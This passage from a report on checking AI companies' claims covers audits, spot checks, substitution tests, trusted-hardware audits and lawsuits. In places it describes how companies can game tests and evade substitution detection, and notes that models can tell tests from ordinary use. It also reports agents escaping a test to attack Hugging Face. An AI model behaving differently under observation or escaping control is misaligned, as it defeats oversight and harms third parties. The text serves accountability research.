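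Local governments seem to have played a part. They face costly restrictions if their county exceeds the limit, and they can issue public warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy. They were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day, which would account for about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data.

More frequent checks reduced the problem. Zou found no significant gap at sites that measured one day in three, although those far from a daily monitor did show signs of gaming. Daily measurement cost about $41,000 a year per site, against $21,000 for one day in six, so the one-day-in-six schedule saved about $12 million a year nationwide. An unpublished random schedule could have kept most of that saving, but the agency chose fixed dates, partly because random ones are harder to administer.

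An AI company that knew when a test was coming, or which accounts the testers used, could make its product behave better during the test. Zou mentions Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution until it was over. Chatbots run on the company's own servers, so testers could not see any special treatment. They can guard against it by using accounts that look like ordinary customers' and by not telling the company about the test in advance.

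In *Artificial Intelligence*, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reports that it covertly tested four widely used chatbots in spring 2026 and got past the safeguards of all four.

Repeated tests have a related weakness, because a company that has seen the questions can prepare for them. Common Sense Media's institute sent ChatGPT the same prompts before and after the launch of the teen version, which made the two rounds comparable. But if a tester publishes its prompts, the developer can train its model to answer them. To detect this, a tester can reuse half of the prompts and replace the rest. If the score rises on the old prompts and stays flat on the new ones, the company has probably mainly improved its answers to the old prompts.

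A spot check cannot surprise a company if the checker has to ask it for access, as with training records or internal test results, because the company can delay or refuse. Local agencies run most official US air monitors, which creates a similar problem. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for signs that their operators had switched them off at convenient times, and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Checkers who depend on a company's cooperation should therefore publish how many checks it refused or cut short. If they leave those checks out, a company can improve its record by refusing the ones it expects to fail.

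### What app stores do when someone challenges a label

App stores are well placed to run spot checks because they hold a copy of every app, review each update and can remove apps that break the rules. Apple told the *Washington Post* in 2021 that it routinely audits privacy labels and works with developers to correct errors. It said it may reject updates or remove an app if the developer does not comply. Google's rules for its Data safety section allow similar steps. In these statements, neither company gives the number of labels it checks or the share it finds false, so outsiders can't calculate how likely a false label is to be caught.

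Apple was responding to a spot check by the newspaper's technology columnist, Geoffrey Fowler. In January 2021, a few weeks after the labels appeared, he tested a couple of dozen apps and found more than a dozen with false or misleading labels. The makers of the game Match 3D and the video platform Rumble then changed their labels. The broadcaster PBS changed how its children's video app communicated with Google, which helped users more than a corrected label would have, because the app itself improved. Fowler's sample was too small and too personal to show how many labels in the store were false.

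Private warnings achieve less. Only two of the 119 Vision Pro developers whom Xiong and colleagues contacted agreed to correct or clarify their labels. Publicity may explain the difference, though a large company such as PBS also has more staff to respond than the maker of a small headset app. Apple reproduced the team's findings, so an app store can confirm a well-documented challenge to a label before it acts.

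Most of the testing could be automated. *Lalaine* ran each of 5,102 apps for three minutes, or about 255 hours in total. At that rate, a store that tested 1,000 apps a week would need 50 hours on one phone, or about four hours on a dozen. Over a year, it would cover about 14% of a collection the size of *Lalaine*'s initial 366,685 apps. If the tool caught 61% of mismatches, each false label would have about a 9% chance of being caught each year.

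People would still have to examine the disputed cases. An outside researcher can't see whether a server stored the data, but an app store can make the developer explain before it approves the developer's next update.

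## Third-party tests and audits

A New York City department reviewed 32 bias audits, but auditors hired by employers and software vendors had made the measurements. The quality of such results depends on who chooses and pays the auditors.

A third-party test measures a product, as when NIST tested face recognition software and Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens. An audit examines a company's claims, records and practices against a standard, as when METR studied Anthropic's internal data on the pace of its research. A test can show that a chatbot gives dangerous answers, but not whether the company knew this before release. An audit can reveal that, though an auditor who reads only records may miss how the product behaves. Companies and lawmakers use both words loosely. New York's "bias audits", for example, are mostly calculations on data that the employer or vendor supplies.

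### When factories hire their own auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's more polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

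In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this system alongside the inspection experiment described earlier. The regulator, auditors and plants all told them the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but visiting a textile plant three times and analysing the samples properly cost about 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors can't have taken all the samples.

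To find out how false the reports were, the researchers sent technicians to repeat the measurements at some of the same plants. The auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the technicians found that 41% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the technicians'. Auditors who invent a reading seem to choose one low enough to pass but not so low that it looks suspicious.

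Across all the pollutants, about 56% of the technicians' readings were within the limits, compared with about 85% of the readings in the auditors' reports. So at least a third of the auditors' passing readings were false.

### What changed when factories stopped choosing

The researchers and the regulator randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old system. The new rules made four changes:

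1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Technicians from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later. The auditors knew that these back-checks would happen but not where.
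4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

An auditor who cheats repeatedly runs a serious risk of being caught when technicians back-check 20% of readings. If the auditor invents ten readings, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that the technicians will repeat at least one of them.

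False passes fell from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had. The old system's problem was therefore its incentives, not a shortage of honest or skilled auditors. Some false reports remained after the reform, as auditors still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where the technicians found 14%.

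About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. The gap shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the readings from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group are capped. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant slightly exceeded the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Accurate audits changed what plants did only where the regulator acted on bad results.

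The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped just as pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every plant under the new rules switched at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors can keep a higher fee without reporting accurately if nobody repeats their measurements, and back-checks do less if plants can still choose a lenient auditor.

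The researchers tentatively estimated that, per plant, the reform cost about $1,300 and brought about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the technicians might have begun to collude with the auditors.

### Certificates issued without tests

Some certifiers have skipped the checking. In 2011 the FTC charged a US business called Tested Green with selling environmental certificates to more than 100 customers without testing any of those customers. The certificates cost $189.95 or $549.95.

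TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, checked its customers at first and promised to recheck them every year. The FTC alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these rechecks, and the company agreed to pay $200,000. Benjamin Edelman, an economist then at Harvard, had already found that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A seal that is easy to get, like an industry pledge with no entry test, appeals most to companies that customers have reason to doubt.

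Government programmes can also certify products carelessly. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office invented 20 products and applied for Energy Star, the US label for energy-efficient goods. It obtained certification for 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The programme had relied on manufacturers' own figures, and the government then began requiring results from accredited laboratories. Investigators could test AI auditors the same way, by submitting a product with known faults and seeing which auditors certify it.

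### Tests that the company did not order

Outsiders can test any product they can buy or use, without the maker's permission or funding. The best-known example in AI is a test of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph.

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on any other group. Buolamwini and Gebru published the results in early 2018 and named the companies. That August, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos. They published the comparison in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*.

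| Company | Named in the earlier study | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Overall error rate, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies had released new versions and improved, most of all on the group where they had done worst. Publicity is a likely cause, but five companies are too few for a firm conclusion. No one had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved. The named companies also knew which kind of photographs the researchers used, and could have focused their improvements on those.

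These results are now out of date. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that guesses a person's sex. The publicity did not fix the wider industry. NIST's 2019 tests of 189 face-matching algorithms, which perform a different task, found the large gaps in false-match rates described earlier. Those gaps were not inevitable, because NIST also found that some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a large set of faces had very small gaps.

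Public tests like this one avoid the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat, but they can only cover what a customer can use. Checking claims about training, security or unreleased models requires an audit, and the company can negotiate the audit's terms.

### Four levels of assurance for AI audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose standard terms for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. An auditor would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as dependence on chatbots.

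An audit can be anything from a short review of documents to months inside a company, so one proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Much of the information the company provides | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, recommended as a starting point for all frontier developers |
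| 2 | Less of what the company says | A broader judgment of risks across the company | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
| 3 | Few assumptions | Conclusions about the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Almost nothing that would allow material deception | Conclusions that hold even if the company tries to deceive the auditor | Not yet feasible |

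Auditors get more access at higher levels. Depending on the scope, they can examine the inside of the model, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, and meeting minutes and other governance records, and they can interview staff. The most sensitive material can stay on the company's premises, where a few members of the audit team read it under a strict confidentiality agreement.

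The right level depends on the claim. An auditor with modest access can check a claim that a chatbot refuses requests for weapon designs. Checking a claim that a company protects its unreleased models takes at least level 2, because that protection depends on staff and procedures as well as software. Checking a claim that a company has no undisclosed, more capable model would take level 4, since an auditor who works from the company's own list of models won't find one that is missing from it.

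By these definitions, METR's October assessment of Anthropic looks closest to level 2, because it covered research across the company but relied on the company's own records. Readers of an audit report need to know its scope and sources, and stating the level would tell them quickly.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. If an auditor approves a model with a particular safety filter and the company then replaces the filter, the approval should lapse automatically. They suggest auditors review slow-changing matters such as governance at intervals, repeat the review after a new release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the rest continuously.

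Their safeguards for independence include public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that depend less on the audited company. They don't choose one, although assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund worked in Gujarat. Several work for organisations that evaluate AI companies or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they know how audits work but also have a stake in the demand for them.

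### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
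- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. They will form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the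 auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The companies will write the standards their auditors check, and they will hire those auditors a month before the standards are due. The early start might help if the auditors can push for stricter standards, but a company can drop an auditor who asks for too much.

In this respect the accord resembles the old system in Gujarat, where the plants chose and paid their auditors, but it lacks some of that system's safeguards. The commitments that Stan and Mascellino describe include no certification of auditors, no limit on how long an auditor can serve a company and no penalty for a false report. The auditors report to the board, not to the public. A company could therefore keep every promise in the accord while outsiders learn only that it has an auditor.

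Professional auditors have made similar complaints. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors and argued that the accord has a large loophole. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor called for rules for the profession, partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Both auditors would gain from such rules, and Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits. But the Gujarat prices support the argument about undercutting, because auditors who skipped the measurements could offer a price that honest auditors couldn't match.

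Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement with many members concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. METR says it has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. An evaluator with strong beliefs about AI risk may be harder for a company to sway but can still favour one side. As with financial ties, the remedy is to disclose the tie and let someone else repeat the work. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's way of allowing independent evaluations would create meaningful oversight.

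### Government testers

Taxpayers fund the government bodies that test AI models, so these bodies don't have to fear losing a client. The main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. OpenAI names both as external evaluators of its models, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues.

In May 2026 the US government announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the Trump administration had renegotiated arrangements made under President Biden. In June, Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by 1 August. They met the deadline, but on 4 August, the day of the first company briefing, the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's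 *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

Companies that were not invited to the briefing had to decide, without knowing the rules, whether to volunteer for a review. Smaller AI developers objected, Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a coalition letter arguing that Congress needs the framework to write its own rules (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

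The government has good reason to keep some test questions secret, but that doesn't justify hiding which risks it tests for or what counts as failing. When it hides these, a company can announce that the government has reviewed its model, but customers can't tell whether the model did well. Since the reviews are voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can also decline to be reviewed.

Outsiders may be unable to reproduce a company's safety findings even when the company cooperates with testers. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK institute tested the model separately. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most open arrangement available at the time, yet key parts of the risk report were redacted and outsiders couldn't reproduce the safety findings.

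### Is the tested model the one that customers use?

A test result applies to one version of a product. After the test, the company may update the model, compress it to make it cheaper to run, or change its filters and instructions. The company may also have submitted a special version for testing.

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model reached second place on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but many readers of the ranking would not have known about it.

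Researchers can sometimes detect a substitution from a model's answers. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing*, a 2024 study of companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models. Anyone can download those models, so the researchers could run the originals and compare the answers.

They sent the same prompts to the original model and to the paid service, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each. A model gives varied answers to the same prompt, so a single difference means nothing. They therefore measured how similar the answers were within each set and between the two sets:

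gap = average similarity within the original's answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If the models are the same, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers from the same set, so the gap is close to zero. If the similarity is 0.60 within each set and 0.50 between them, the gap is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.20. The researchers then checked whether the gap was larger than chance would produce between two sets of answers from the original model.

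In one test, 11 of 31 services gave answers that did not match the original model. Compression, a software bug or different settings could also change the answers, so this doesn't show that 11 companies cheated their customers. The test also misses some changes. In trials with known alterations, it typically caught them about 77% of the time.

A provider can avoid detection fairly easily, for example by sending only 10% of requests to a cheaper model and the rest to the real one. The measured gap between its answers and the real model's then shrinks with the square of that share, so 0.20 becomes 0.002, and the tester needs far more answers to tell it from chance. Will Cai and colleagues concluded in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests based only on a model's text are weak against subtle or adaptive substitution. Tests that use the probability the model assigned to each word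 work better, but many services don't reveal those probabilities.

For models that customers can't download, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, outsiders have no original to compare with. They can repeat a test every week and notice that the answers have changed, but they can't tell whether an auditor approved the model from before or after the change.

Secure hardware offers a way around this. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype audit on this principle in *Attestable Audits*, published in 2025, and tried it on a Llama model. In outline, the method works like this:

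1. The company loads its model into the sealed area, and the auditor loads the test.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model at all.
3. The test runs inside the sealed area, and the processor signs a record of the fingerprint and the score.
4. When a customer later uses the service, the processor that runs the model signs its fingerprint too, and the customer's software checks that the two match.

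This also answers part of the objection about confidentiality, because the company never sees the test questions and the auditor never sees the model. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the model is the same, not that the test was good. The company can also change its filters and instructions without affecting the fingerprint if they run outside the sealed area. Legitimate updates change the fingerprint too, so the company must repeat the test after each one.

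In 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, a hardware attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract its secret signing keys using equipment that costs less than $1,000. A company being audited has that access to its own servers, so auditors would probably need to inspect the machines or put them in someone else's building.

Even a perfect match leaves one problem, because models can now sometimes tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently in each.

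### Objections to outside audits

Audits take time, and AI products change quickly. METR needed about 11 weeks to estimate how fast Anthropic's research was moving. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a strong objection to judging a model by one thorough audit before release, but a weaker one to auditing security or how a company makes release decisions, since those change more slowly.

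Companies also object that auditors would see trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already accept this risk with financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they pay to break into their computer systems. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a compromise for published research, in which the strength of a claim depends on who can check it. If a company publishes everything needed to repeat a test, it can make the claim in full. If only a confidential panel or approved auditor can see the evidence, the company must qualify the claim. If no outsider can see it, the company can describe what it did but can't use the result to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

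A shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve. Random assignment needs a pool of auditors, and while Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, far fewer organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models. Scarcity could help in one way, because an auditor with plenty of other work depends less on any one client. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that a few large auditors with reputations to protect may do better than many small ones, but say the record in the United States shows that such auditors aren't enough without oversight.

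Financial auditing is a partial model for AI auditing. After accounting scandals, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which would have its standards approved by the government and could withdraw accreditation. But companies still choose and pay their financial auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

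AI companies may write the standards they are audited against. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which US brokers fund and which works under government supervision. The companies know their models best, so the tests would be worse without them. But they benefit from standards they already meet. Responsible Care's certification, for example, checked management systems instead of results. Government approval of the final standard, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would give some protection if the standard is public.

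Back-checks would be the hardest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. A technician could measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar reading if the auditor had been honest, but two organisations often get different scores on the same AI benchmark. Before anyone can pay AI auditors for accuracy, the auditors will have to record the model version, prompts and settings well enough for a second team to repeat the test. Companies and regulators could introduce random assignment and a central fund first, because neither depends on repeatable tests.

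## Legal liability for false claims

In Gujarat, accurate audits made plants cleaner only where the regulator punished bad results. When an AI company publishes a false claim, any punishment usually comes from a lawsuit or settlement, and most of the laws that apply are much older than AI.

### Who can sue, and what they must prove

Laws against deceptive business practices cover claims to customers. In the US, Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC has to show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or that anyone lost money.

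Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, but every state has a similar law that its attorney general can enforce, and customers can usually sue under these laws too. Oregon's law covers words, conduct and failures to disclose facts, according to guidance from the Oregon Department of Justice (2024).

The FTC has little power to take money from first-time offenders. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC couldn't use its usual route through the federal courts to recover customers' losses, and the agency generally can't fine a company that hasn't broken a specific rule or an earlier order. IntelliVision and Workado paid nothing when they settled. States can often seek more money. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

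Securities law covers claims to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, can act against a false statement that a reasonable investor would consider important. For some offences it needs to show only that the company was careless. Investors can also sue, but they normally have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused their loss.

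The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public, because it is then liable for an important false statement in its registration document even if it made an honest mistake. Anthropic's November statement about its AI research threshold was in such a document. Investors would find it harder to sue over an error in a risk report on its website.

A buyer can also sue under contract and warranty law. In the US, a seller's factual statement about goods can become a binding promise, called an express warranty, if it forms part of the deal. The buyer must prove that the product fell short and that this caused a loss, but the seller's intentions don't matter. Lawmakers wrote these rules for goods, so they fit software subscriptions awkwardly. Sellers' standard contracts often provide the service "as is", cap liability at the fees paid, and exclude promises made outside the contract,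 including those in advertisements.

A large buyer can negotiate better terms. Ontario's contracts for AI scribes, for example, could have capped the share of notes with invented patient information and required a refund from any vendor that exceeded the cap. People who use a free chatbot can't bargain like this, and a job applicant rejected by hiring software has no contract with the vendor.

Vague claims mostly fall outside these laws. The FTC doesn't pursue "puffery", which is praise no reasonable customer would treat as fact, and warranty law excludes opinions. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a health insurer had said it had policies and procedures for complying with the law. Regulators then found serious failures, and investors sued. A US appeals court ruled against them because the statements were too generic for investors to rely on. A company that says it is "committed to responsible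 AI" would have the same defence. A vague word is riskier if one of its reasonable meanings can be measured, as with "bias" in the IntelliVision case.

### When a false claim still pays

Economists usually model deterrence as a comparison between what a company gains from breaking the law and what it can expect to lose. A false claim doesn't pay if:

detection probability × penalty > gain from the false claim

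The penalty for a false claim includes everything the company loses if someone discovers it, such as fines, legal costs and lost customers. Suppose a vendor of hiring software earns an extra $3 million by falsely advertising it as unbiased.

| Detection probability | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does the false claim pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $50 million | $1 million | Yes |
| 2% | $160 million | $3.2 million | No |
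| 10% | $50 million | $5 million | No |
| 50% | $7 million | $3.5 million | No |

A $50 million fine does not deter a false claim if the probability of detection is 2%, because the company expects to lose only $1 million. A $7 million fine is enough if the company has an even chance of being caught. After a false claim is detected, someone also has to sue and win. If agencies succeeded against only a quarter of the companies that testers caught, the 10% in the third row would fall to 2.5%, the expected penalty would be $1.25 million, and the false claim would be profitable again.

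The company's assets also limit the penalty. A vendor with only $10 million can't pay more than that, so no fine will deter it unless its chance of being caught is above 30%. Making a company return its gains isn't enough either, because a company that expects to keep them even occasionally still profits on average. An order that only makes the company stop deters even less.

The app store described earlier had a 0.36% chance of catching a particular false label each year. At that rate, only a penalty above about $2.8 million would deter a developer who earned $10,000 a year from undeclared data. Removing the app from the store would cost most small developers far less.

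Real companies don't calculate this precisely. An executive may gain personally from a claim while the shareholders pay the fine, so a penalty that looks large enough to deter the company may not deter the executive. A cautious company, however, may drop a claim even when a penalty is much less likely.

### Lost reputation can cost more than the fine

In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 companies that the SEC pursued between 1978 and 2002 for misstating their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, but the researchers estimated that damage to the companies' reputations cost them more than 7.5 times as much.

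The estimate of reputational damage is the fall in each company's market value as the misconduct came to light, minus the part that corrected the inflated share price and the part that reflected expected legal penalties. It represents the sales and cheap financing that investors expect the company to lose. It also includes any error in the other two estimates, so it is less certain than the legal costs.

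For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar plus about $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation. If the inflated dollar counts as the company's gain, losing it and paying the legal penalties deters the company only if its chance of being caught is above about 74% (1 / 1.36). Adding the reputational losses lowers that threshold to about 25%. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. On these rough figures, reputational losses are the main reason for companies to fear being caught.

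However, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found in 2005 that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, with little sign of further reputational damage. A likely reason is that pollution, unlike false accounts, harms neighbours rather than the investors whose money the company needs.

Legal penalties for false AI claims matter most when the people harmed aren't the company's customers. A hospital that finds out its sepsis software is less accurate than advertised can buy from someone else, but an employer may never notice that its biased hiring software rejects good applicants.

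### The SEC's cases on exaggerated AI

The SEC has brought several cases against companies and founders who exaggerated their AI, a practice known as "AI washing". In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers. Delphia paid $225,000 for advertising that its AI used clients' data to pick investments, which the SEC found was false. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

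In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which had told investors that its drive-through software eliminated the need for people to take orders, although the vast majority of orders needed human help. Presto paid no fine, partly because of its poor finances, which shows the limits of fines against companies that can't pay them.

Founders face greater risks, including prison, which is harder to dismiss as a cost of doing business than a fine. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with deceiving investors who had put in more than $42 million. He had said that AI completed customers' purchases, but prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors did the work by hand.

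In each of these cases, the company had made a plain factual claim about how its technology worked, which its own records or staff could contradict. None of the cases depended on whether a product was safe or fair. Safety claims are usually vaguer. Investors are also likely to care more about whether a product works than whether it is fair, so it is harder to show that a false fairness claim affected their decisions.

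Private investors have also been filing more cases. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that counts securities class actions, recorded seven related to AI in 2023 and 15 in 2024.

### Oregon's suit and California's suit

On 17 November 2026, Oregon sued OpenAI in a state court for at least $2.035 billion. Attorney General Dan Rayfield accused the company of endangering children and "lying to parents" about ChatGPT's safety, according to his department's announcement (Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). The state also wants stronger safeguards and a civil penalty for each wilful violation of its trade practices law.

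*Oregon Says ChatGPT's Teen Safety Tools Don't Work* (Megaw, 2026) reports that the complaint relies partly on Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens, citing the findings on age detection, parental alerts and missing crisis referrals.

Some of these results support a claim of deception better than others. OpenAI promised "stronger" protections, not a particular rate of crisis referrals, so the missing referrals are better evidence of a weak product than of a false statement. According to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), the state also alleges that the teen version didn't alert parents when children asked about subjects such as suicide. That allegation is too strong as a general statement, because some parents in the tests did receive alerts.

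The state may do better with facts that OpenAI left out, since Oregon's law covers omissions. Parents would have wanted to know, for example, that the eating-disorder alerts started late and that there was a three-hour wait after linking accounts. The state must also justify the amount it seeks. Rayfield told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the suit, which could make it harder to prove $2 billion in losses to the state.

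OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company would keep consulting experts and strengthening its protections, and that it supports rules for the whole AI industry. OpenAI did not address the state's specific allegations in the replies that Megaw and OPB reported.

California sued a day before Oregon, mainly over OpenAI's conduct. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California alleges that OpenAI developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and created a public nuisance, the legal term for interfering with rights a whole community shares. The state could win that claim without proving that OpenAI said anything false.

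Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state also calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Whether the lower number misled anyone depends on how OpenAI described it. An outside tester would be unlikely to find this discrepancy, but a state can demand records, and California had subpoenaed OpenAI in September.

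OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It said it had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents counted as one violation, the fines would total about $265,000 for both defendants. But California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication separately. In a case about the marketing of pelvic implants, they fined Johnson & Johnson about $302 million at $1,250 per violation. Much of the deterrent effect therefore depends on what the court counts as a violation.

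Other cases suggest how large these payments could become. Eight states sued OpenAI separately in October, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) says their approach had won $942 million from Meta, the owner of Facebook. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had also agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. But Meta faced a much larger group of states, and no court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI's statements to parents were deceptive.

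### The FTC cancels one of its AI orders

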